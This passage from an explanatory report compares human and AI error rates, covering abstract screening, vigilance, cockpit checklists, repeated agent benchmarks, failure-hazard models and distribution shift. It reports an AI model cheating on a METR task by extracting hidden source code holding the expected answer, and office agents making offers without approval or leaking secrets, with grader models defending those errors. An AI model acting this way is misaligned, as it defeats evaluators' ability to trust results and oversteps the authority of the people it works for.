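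The students were reading papers in a foreign language, and many had little experience. Those with experience got 29% of the numbers wrong, and the rest got 39% wrong. Zhu and colleagues also describe two earlier trials that compared double extraction with extraction by one person and verification by another. The error rates differed little, at 14.5% for double extraction and 17.7% for verification in one trial, and 15% and 16% in the other. All of these rates are far higher than those for typing.

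### Screening abstracts

Before extracting data, reviewers decide which papers are relevant, usually by reading thousands of abstracts. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 reviews by an American research centre. Two people had independently screened each of 139,467 abstracts, and an abstract went forward if either accepted it. Others then read the full papers and drew up a final list. Wang and colleagues counted a screening decision as an error if it disagreed with that list.

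By this measure, 10.76% of the decisions were wrong. The rate varied by medical field, from 5.76% in hematology to 21.11% in primary care. Screening one abstract takes about 0.9 minutes, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite. At that rate, a person would screen 67 abstracts an hour and make about seven errors.

Most of these errors were probably harmless. About three quarters of them or more were abstracts that a reviewer accepted and somebody later ruled out after reading the whole paper, which takes a few minutes. Often the reviewer could not have known better, because the abstract left out the detail that mattered. Rejecting a relevant paper is more serious, because it can lose a study for good. These wrong rejections made up at most 2.74% of decisions, since the final list contained 5.48% of the papers and at least one of the two reviewers had accepted the abstract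 of each.

The count omits the most serious errors, in which both reviewers rejected a relevant paper. Those papers never reached the final list, so checking the list could not reveal the errors.

A fair comparison of automated and human screening has to count wrong rejections separately from wrong acceptances. Wang and colleagues conclude that a tool with an error rate similar to people's is probably good enough and could replace one of the two reviewers, but the overall error rate is a poor test of this. A program that rejected every abstract would find no studies, yet it would be wrong on only 5.48% of decisions, about half the human rate.

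### Watching for rare signals

Some routine jobs consist almost entirely of waiting for something to go wrong. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators were missing targets late in their shifts, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. His subjects watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report occasional double steps. Detection fell reliably after the first half hour, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research.

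The review reproduces results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75% over a session of up to two hours, so misses rose from about 4.5 an hour to 7.5. In the other two, it fell from roughly 70% to just over 50%, so misses rose from about nine an hour to nearly 15. The pace and difficulty of the task stayed the same, so the increase came from time spent on it.

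Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline by giving people a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on their performance. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect, which fits Swain and Guttmann's view that telling skilled operators to be more careful is usually pointless. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, another psychologist, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

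Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Watchers might become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they might see just as well but demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal, which produces more misses but fewer false alarms. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people had become more cautious, while Mackworth and Taylor found that they had become less able to tell signal from background. Jerison and Pickett proposed a simpler explanation the same year, that people sometimes stop looking. Someone who looks away reports nothing, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two effects.

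Errors depend on how rare the signal is as well as how long people watch for it. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, also described in *The vigilance decrement*, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. These targets appeared in between 2% and 36% of the rows. When targets were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. Apparently they came to expect no target and needed stronger evidence before reporting one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues later found that people searching images also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

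People who check work that is nearly always right may miss errors because they see them so rarely. At the pooled rate for single entry, a checker who reads 1,000 fields an hour would come across about three errors an hour. If the error rate fell to one in 10,000 fields, the checker would see one every ten hours. In the experiments that followed Mackworth's, signals appeared every two minutes, and people still missed a quarter to a half of them by the end of the session.

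People on real watch duty have more reason to stay alert than volunteers, who lose nothing by missing a double step on a dial. But if urging people on had no effect in Mackworth's experiments, higher stakes may not help much either.

### Errors in the cockpit

The airline pilot Ben Berman observed 60 ordinary flights by three airlines from the spare cockpit seat and recorded every deviation from the airline's written procedures. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, a report for NASA, Dismukes and Berman (2010) count 899 deviations: 194 in using checklists, 391 in monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot, and 314 in flying and operating the aircraft. The total per flight ranged from 1 to 38, with an average of 15.

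These are called deviations because Berman could not tell which were accidental, and some may have been sensible. Many were plainly errors. On one flight, the first officer read "Doors?" from the checklist and the captain answered "Closed" while looking down at his flight bag. The first officer noticed that a cargo door was open.

The flights averaged two hours and totalled about 120, which gives 7.5 deviations an hour for a two-person crew. The table shows how that figure changes with the definition of an error. The last row gives the rate for the 31 flights for which Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences, assuming those flights also averaged two hours.

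| What counts as an error | Number | Per flight | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deviation | 899 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Any deviation except late or omitted 1,000-foot callouts | 762 | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| Any deviation between takeoff and landing | 604 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| Deviations in flying and operating the aircraft | 314 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Deviations that put the aircraft in an undesired state | 44 (on 31 flights) | 1.4 | 0.7 |

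The third row matches the trainers' five errors an hour, and Shane Bush attributed his figures to a NASA study of pilots. But Berman watched ordinary flights, so Bush's figure of 11 errors an hour in emergencies must have come from somewhere else. The five errors an hour in the third row are also the total for two pilots, or 2.5 each.

An hourly rate does not suit this work, because longer flights did not have more deviations than shorter ones. Cruise, usually the longest phase, accounted for only 8% of deviations, while 19% happened before the aircraft left the gate. A crew that makes 15 deviations on a one-hour flight has ten times the hourly rate of a crew that makes 15 on a ten-hour flight, even though both did the same preparation, climb and descent.

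The 1,000-foot callouts in the second row are the largest single group. All three airlines required the pilot who was not flying to announce when the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of its assigned altitude. Pilots omitted this callout or made it late 137 times, and Berman counted it as late if an automatic chime sounded first. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, a 2010 article for pilots, Berman and Dismukes point out that climb and descent are busy, and that a pilot who puts a radio call first may be managing the workload well. The autopilot usually levels the aircraft correctly without the callout. But the callout guards against a wrongly set autopilot, and a crew that habitually skips it loses that protection.

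The error probability, like the hourly rate, depends on what is counted. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities. At one airline, a flight involved 197 checklist items, counting challenges and responses separately, and the crews in the study averaged 3.2 checklist deviations a flight, or 1.6% per item. The estimate falls below 1% only because a pilot can get each item wrong in several ways, such as using the wrong words or failing to look at the switch, and each way counts as an opportunity.

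Somebody caught and corrected 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18%. The pilots caught 129 of these, or 14% of the total. Air traffic controllers caught 17, and Berman, who had to speak up if he saw a serious hazard, caught 11. The share caught varied widely with the type of deviation. Pilots or others caught 14 of 18 wrong settings on the autopilot's control panel, but only 1 of 113 cases in which a pilot failed to verify something. A wrong autopilot setting soon shows in the aircraft's behaviour, but a missed check usually has no visible effect.

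Rank probably also affected how often pilots caught each other's deviations. Captains caught 28% of the deviations first officers made while flying, and first officers caught 12% of those captains made. Berman could not tell whether the first officers had failed to notice the deviations or had decided not to correct the captain.

Dismukes and Berman cite higher rates of correction from other studies, with 36% in an earlier set of cockpit observations and 63% in a simulator. They think their own figure is lower partly because Berman wrote down even trivial deviations, which crews have little reason to correct. He also had little chance of seeing a pilot reach for the wrong switch and stop in time.

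Repeated checks can all miss the same error. On one flight, a first officer forgot to put the pressurization system into flight mode, and the crew missed the mistake on two checklists that covered the setting. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed a wrong pressurization setting during preflight procedures and again on two checklists. Both pilots apparently passed out as the aircraft climbed, and it flew on by autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people on board.

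Berman worked alone, so nobody could check his counts against a second observer's. He judged whether pilots had looked at an instrument by the direction of their heads, so he would have missed a pilot who faced the right panel but read the wrong dial. The pilots also knew he was there. Captains flew 37 of the 60 flights, although pilots normally take turns, and Dismukes and Berman suspect that some captains chose to fly because someone was watching. If so, they were probably also more careful than usual, and unobserved crews would make more than 15 deviations a flight.

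## Repeated tests of AI systems on the same tasks

Testers can give an AI system the same task as many times as the budget allows, with the system keeping no memory of earlier attempts, which they can't do with a human worker. Repeating the task shows whether the system fails every time or only occasionally, and these two patterns need different kinds of checking.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmark makers typically run each task only once and report a single success rate.

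### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two AI systems each complete about 80% of 100 tasks. One always fails the same 20 tasks and completes the rest. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing any task on each attempt. Running each task once gives both systems about the same score.

Testers can use two measures to distinguish occasional success from consistent success. Pass@k is the share of tasks a system completes in at least one of k independent runs, and pass^k is the share it completes in all k. Pass@1 is the ordinary average success rate.

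| Measure | Predictable system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in 3 runs (pass@3) | 80% | 99.2% |
| Success in all 3 runs (pass^3) | 80% | 51.2% |
| Success in all 10 runs (pass^10) | 80% | 10.7% |

The predictable system fails the same 20 tasks every time, so running it again doesn't help, but a manager who learns which tasks they are can give them to a person and leave the rest unchecked. The erratic system can fail any task, but a second run will often disagree with the first and so expose an error. A seller who shows customers the best of three attempts could advertise the erratic system as having a 99.2% success rate. A customer who needs it to do the same job correctly three days in a row would get that about half the time.

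METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports repeated tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

With only a handful of runs, cubing a system's observed success rate overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky streak raises the result more than an unlucky one lowers it. If a system passes a task in four runs out of five, cubing 80% gives 51%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes the usual estimator, which divides the number of ways to choose three of the successful runs by the number of ways to choose three of all the runs. In this example, that gives 4 out of 10, or 40%.

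### Three attempts at everyday office work

The fullest recent test of this kind, *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents 100 office tasks. An AI agent is a language model, a program that generates text, connected to tools such as email and files so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Each task was a working day in a small simulated organization, and the jobs came from 60 occupations. Other language models played the 482 coworkers. The work itself, such as updating a schedule or sending an email, was easy, but it was hard to know whose approval the agent needed, what it could promise and what it had to keep private.

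The tasks have 566 checks in all, each covering one thing the agent must do or must not do. A run passes only if it passes every check. Barres and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each task three times.

The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, passed 68.2% of the time on a single run. Of the 94 tasks for which all three of its runs received a grade, it passed 47 (50.0%) every time, passed 32 in some runs but not others, and never passed 15. It therefore passed 84.0% at least once. If every task had been equally hard for it, with the same 68.2% average, it would have passed about 97% of tasks at least once and 32% every time. If it had failed the same tasks every time, both figures would have been about 68%.

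In one of the mixed tasks, the agent acts as a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent passed all the checks in one run. In the other two, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those two runs it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser already had the email. The task still counts as solved under pass@3. In 16 of the 32 mixed tasks, the agent did something the task forbade in at least one failing run, so an employer could not simply have told it to try again.

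The other agents also did much worse on three successes in a row than on one success in three.

| Agent | Single run | At least once in 3 | Every time in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 (OpenAI), highest effort | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), highest effort | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), high effort | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Astra 6 (OpenAI), highest effort | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
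| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), highest effort | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| Devin (Cognition), running Opus 5.5 at high effort | 35.0% | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Astra 6 and Opus 5.5 had similar average scores. Opus 5.5 solved more of the tasks at least once, but Astra 6 succeeded on every attempt at far more of them.

On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical, such as copying a figure correctly, and 69.7% of those whose difficulty was organizational. They did worst on organizational checks of discretion and fairness, passing 61.3%. The most common discretion failure was revealing a secret while refusing to share it. With more reasoning effort, agents failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often.

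The technical failure rate of 7.2% per check is close to the error rate of 6.57% per field that Garza and colleagues found for people abstracting medical charts. The similarity means little, because a check can cover much more work than a field.

### People in the same jobs

Barres and colleagues compared people and agents more directly by having 54 professionals do some of the same workdays. Those who worked alone met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed 6.2% of their workdays. On 27 tasks, people and agents were graded on the same checks, though the people had an AI assistant on 126 of their 186 workdays. The average agent still outscored them by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 points on organizational checks other than discretion. On discretion and fairness, it led by one point, which could easily be chance.

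The set-up favored the agents. The participants were new to the simulated company, and its clock ran eight times faster than real time, while an agent's turn took 30 simulated seconds no matter how much it read. Participants explained 286 of the checks they missed, and for 204 of these they said they would, or probably would, have met the check in their own job. People tend to overrate how well they would have done, but time pressure and unfamiliarity, the two conditions with the largest multipliers in HEART, probably account for many of the misses. The result therefore doesn't show that agents are more reliable than experienced staff, but it does suggest that agents have no advantage in discretion even when they have a large one in everything else.

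The agents' scores are also a poor guide to ordinary office work because of how Barres and colleagues chose the tasks. AI coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, an automatic filter passed 510, and the researchers accepted 100, each of which at least one of four trial models had failed at least once. This selection makes the tasks harder than ordinary work. It probably exaggerates inconsistency too, since it excludes tasks that the trial models always completed. It may also put some agents at a disadvantage, because three of the four trial models were among those tested later and the fourth was an earlier version of another tested model.

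### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether reliability improves as models become more accurate. They developed twelve measures from four ideas used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What it covers | Number of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same actions and similar cost on every run | 4 |
| Robustness | Performance despite tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions | 3 |
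| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | 3 |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm results | 2 |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated customers. They used 26 of its airline tasks, which involve actions such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Every agent attempted every task five times.

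The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where possible, but outcomes still varied. The number of other requests a server is handling can cause tiny rounding differences, which can change a word in the model's output. One changed word early in a task can lead an agent to take different steps afterwards.

Over 24 months of releases, AI agents' overall reliability rose only slightly, while their accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents' average confidence came noticeably closer to their average success rate, and the newest agents broke fewer rules. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Agents became hardly more consistent, and on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong.

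The trend is flat partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues built the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and one measure of predictability. They left safety out because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those two had little room to rise.

The consistency measure can also reward failure. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculate:

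outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. With many runs, the predictable system in the earlier example would score 1 and the erratic system 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggested that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The formula may also be part of the reason, since a model too weak to complete any task would score 1.

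CoworkerBench tested newer models, and its results allow the same calculation. From Astra 6 to Astra 6.2, both at highest effort, the success rate on a single run rose by about 18 percentage points, but the share of tasks completed on all three runs rose by only 10. The share of tasks with mixed results grew from 21% to 34%, and outcome consistency fell from 0.81 to 0.70. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has an outcome consistency of 0.78, although it passed only 13.7% of the time. An employer would still choose Astra 6.2 because it completes more tasks on all three runs, but would find it harder to predict which tasks it will fail. Some of the apparent improvement may come from how the tasks were selected, since Astra 6 was one of the four trial models.

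Pass^k is therefore more useful than consistency to someone who needs the work done correctly, though it still measures only repeated attempts at the same task.

### Faulty answer keys

A test can only be as accurate as its answer key. Suppose a key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions and the scorer marks every correct answer to those questions as an error. A perfect system would score 98.0%, and a system that gets one question in 1,000 wrong would score about 97.9%. The faulty key lowers each score by about 2 percentage points, about twenty times the difference between the two systems. A score of 100% would be a bad sign, because the system would have to match all 20 wrong answers in the key, perhaps after seeing the key in training.

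Real answer keys can contain far more errors than that. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Agents' accuracy rose significantly on the clean tasks. Their predictability improved most, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because a wrong key makes a correct agent fail on every run.

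Office tasks often have no simple answer key, so Barres and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Two human reviewers who graded the same checks independently agreed 90.4% of the time, and a reviewer agreed with the judge 93.1% of the time. The reviewers then discussed their verdicts and settled every check on 150 runs. The judge passed eight runs that the reviewers failed, and agreed with them on the rest. An agent could therefore get a perfect score from this judge and still have failed some of its tasks. Graders would also have to agree far more than 90% of the time for a test like this to establish an error rate of one in 1,000.

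Grading is less reliable without written checks. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read 446 runs and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge had marked as failures. In the television example, the models read the two bad workdays 30 times and approved every time, and in 19 readings they described the unauthorised offer and defended it. An office that used such a model to check its agents' work would miss most of these errors.

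### From task length to failures per hour

None of these results gives an error rate per hour. METR's time horizons come closest, because they relate an agent's success rate to how long a task takes a person.

METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, with success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs.

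METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task.

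METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the models as becoming more capable and harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

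The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to turn a horizon into an hourly rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing during each minute of work, as measured by the time a person would need. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

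The horizon for any other success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 99% horizon is 10 × 0.0145 hours, or about 9 minutes, and the 99.9% horizon is about 52 seconds. Each additional nine in the success rate shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

The same agent would have a hazard of ln(2) ÷ 10, or about 0.07 failures per hour of human work, which is one failure every 14 hours. This rate counts failures of whole tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to the roughly three errors an hour of a typist who enters 1,000 fields. An agent may make dozens of slips, correct them and succeed, and a failed task may contain one error or many. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that works five times as fast would fail about 0.35 times per hour of actual time.

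People do not do well on this measure either. Ord noted that the people in METR's original data succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. If they failed at a constant rate, that rate would be 0.46 failures an hour, nearly seven times the agent's. However, these participants had little background on each task, and METR had asked them to work as quickly as possible.

### Whether the hazard is constant

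Ord's main evidence was that a constant hazard fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. A plausible explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps and an agent rarely recovers from a failed step, so doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success.

If an agent's hazard of failure were constant, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that, across models, 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would suggest.

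Gus Hamilton later fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with task length:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the task length and s sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard.

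The choice of curve makes little difference near 50% but a large difference near 99%. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 10 hours in each case.

| Curve | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | about 9 minutes |
| METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon | about 3 minutes |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | about 30 seconds |

Ord reports a larger gap on the fitted data, where the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. The data are insufficient to show which curve is right, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says an accurate figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. Kwa and colleagues could not measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

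A falling curve also does not prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure each hour, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. An agent would complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and about 43% of three-hour tasks. Someone who read these figures as a single curve would conclude that the chance of failure drops from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, even though it stays constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and Zhao proved that curves like METR's cannot rule out even a hazard that rises within each task.

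Repeated runs can help test whether the hazard on each task is constant. If it is, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally hard two-hour task, so an agent should complete one-hour tasks twice in a row as often as it completes two-hour tasks once. In the example, both figures are 53%. If the agent does worse on the two-hour tasks, the hazard is rising.

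Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the strongest models, the evidence leaned towards a rising hazard. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, this pattern appeared in all five of those models in METR's older data and in three of five in the newer data. The pattern disappeared in the newer data when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, so whether the hazard rises is far from settled.

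It also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result and the next numbers on two lists. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew to 96. Longer lists in the instructions caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b.

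These are small models doing arithmetic, and stronger agents may do better on long software tasks. If they have the same weakness, though, an error probability measured on short jobs will be too low for the same steps in a long job, and compounding it over those steps will underestimate the long job's chance of failure. Breaking the job up may help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level of a short chain. In practice, someone would have to check that value first.

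## What happens when conditions differ from the test

An error probability measured in a test holds for cases like the ones in the test. Once a system is in use, suppliers redesign their forms, customers send different requests and regulators revise their rules. Distribution shifts like these can multiply the error rate even though the system itself hasn't changed.

### Three kinds of change

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), a study of how image and text classifiers age, divides these shifts into three kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. In a label shift, some categories become more or less common. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes.

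A new invoice layout is a covariate shift. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) cites an older program that read electricity bills with 91.86% precision on six layouts it had seen in training. On a seventh layout it had not seen, its precision was 67.20%, so the share of extracted values that were wrong rose from about 8% to 33%.

A seasonal surge of unusual insurance claims changes the mix of cases. Suppose a system errs on 0.1% of common claims and 20% of rare ones. If 1% of claims are rare, its overall error probability is:

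0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%

After a storm, 5% of claims are of the rare type:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

At 1,000 claims an hour, the system's errors rise from 3 an hour to 11, although it handles each type of claim as well as before. An ordinary test gives little warning of this. A sample of 1,000 claims from the quiet season would contain about ten rare ones, and there is an 11% chance that the system would get all ten right, leaving the tester with no sign that rare claims are a problem.

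Revising a coding rule causes concept drift, because the correct answer for the same record can change. Doctors summarise a tumour's size and spread in a short code, which is used to assign a stage. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of T2aN2bM0, which is stage IIIB under an updated grouping. A model that learned the previous grouping can assign an outdated stage.

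Laws also change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on legal questions that depended on amendments passed after their training data ended. Without access to outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 gave the right outcome about 40% of the time, and none of its legal reasoning was correct. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. A model that keeps applying the old law would be expected to score lower than that. The models rarely declined to answer.

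A model can also blend old and new rules. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) has a separate error category for answers that combine outdated and current medical guidance. Such answers may be harder for a reviewer to catch than plainly outdated ones, because part of each is up to date.

### A limit on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a system that makes yes-or-no decisions can do in new conditions. In words:

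error in use ≤ error in training conditions + difference between the conditions + error of the best single rule for both

In symbols, where h is the rule the system has learned, S stands for the training conditions and T for the conditions in use:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The middle term, ½ d, compares pairs of rules that the system could have learned. Any two rules disagree on some share of cases, and that share may differ between training and use. The term equals the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error of any single rule, counting its error in training conditions plus its error in use.

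The bound follows from three facts. The system's error in use is at most the best rule's error in use plus the share of cases on which the two disagree. That share is at most ½ d greater in use than in training. In training, it is at most the system's error plus the best rule's error.

In the insurance example, the storm changes only the mix of claims, moving 4% of them from the common type to the rare one, so ½ d is at most 4 percentage points. If some rule gets every claim right, λ is zero, and the bound on the error in use is 0.3% + 4%, or 4.3%. The actual error is 1.1%, so the bound is correct but loose.

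The bound doesn't guarantee a small error when the difference between conditions, d, is unknown, because ½ d can be as high as 100 percentage points. Testers need a sample of inputs from the new conditions to estimate d, and they don't have one before the system goes into use.

Even with a sample, the estimate is imprecise, so Ben-David and colleagues add a term for this. For a very simple family of rules, with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, the extra term is about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence with 10,000 inputs from each set of conditions. Getting it below 0.1 points would take more than 7 billion inputs from each. Modern networks are far more flexible, so they would need even more.

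The λ term is even harder to estimate, because doing so requires correct answers from the new conditions, not just inputs. If a revised rule changes the right answer for 5% of records but the records themselves look the same as before, the difference term is zero. But no single set of answers can be right under both versions of the rule, so λ is at least 5%, and a system that was perfect before the revision now gets 5% of records wrong.

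*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes a more general argument. Two sets of future conditions can be equally consistent with the training data yet require different answers. A system that learns only from that data cannot tell which it will face, so nobody can guarantee that its error will be low in both.

### ImageNet and WILDS

A change in conditions can be too subtle for the testers to notice. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets for two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original instructions and, for ImageNet, hired workers on the same online marketplace. Every model they tested did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

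Recht and colleagues traced the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest of their new candidate images, the models' scores returned almost exactly to their original levels. If the cause had been a decade of tuning models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

Better models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates grew by a larger factor. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8. A much weaker method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and its error rate rose by a factor of 1.9. For a claim of near-zero error, this factor matters more than the change in accuracy. A system that makes one error in 100,000 cases could make ten times as many errors while losing less than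 a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy.

Larger changes in conditions reduce performance more. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real work, such as a new hospital or a later year. It also tested three training methods designed to cope with shifts, and the last column of the table gives the best result of the three.

| Task and shift | Accuracy in the comparison conditions | Accuracy after the shift | Best of three special methods |
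|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Classifying land use from later satellite images, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% |
| Completing code in new software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Spotting toxic comments, average against worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |

On three of these four tasks, all the special methods did worse than ordinary training. They helped only on the toxic comments task, where the training data already included the groups and the problem was that the average hid the worst group's results.

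Unfamiliarity does not explain every gap in the table. The 93.2% for tumours comes from slides at the hospitals used in training, and the new hospital's slides may have been harder. The satellite figures avoid this problem because the 48.6% comes from a model that was tested on the same kind of images but had also trained on some images of that kind.

Koh and colleagues also chose their datasets because the drops were large. They list several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including recognising objects from a car in new places and judging the sentiment of product reviews across categories and years. WILDS is therefore evidence of how bad a shift can be, but we can't use it to estimate the effect of a typical shift.

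### Shortcut learning

Large drops in accuracy often happen because a system has learned something other than what its makers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test cases resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the objects.

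A system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well at the hospitals that had supplied its training scans but surprisingly badly at others. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token on the scans, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. This let it predict pneumonia reasonably well without learning much about what the disease looks like.

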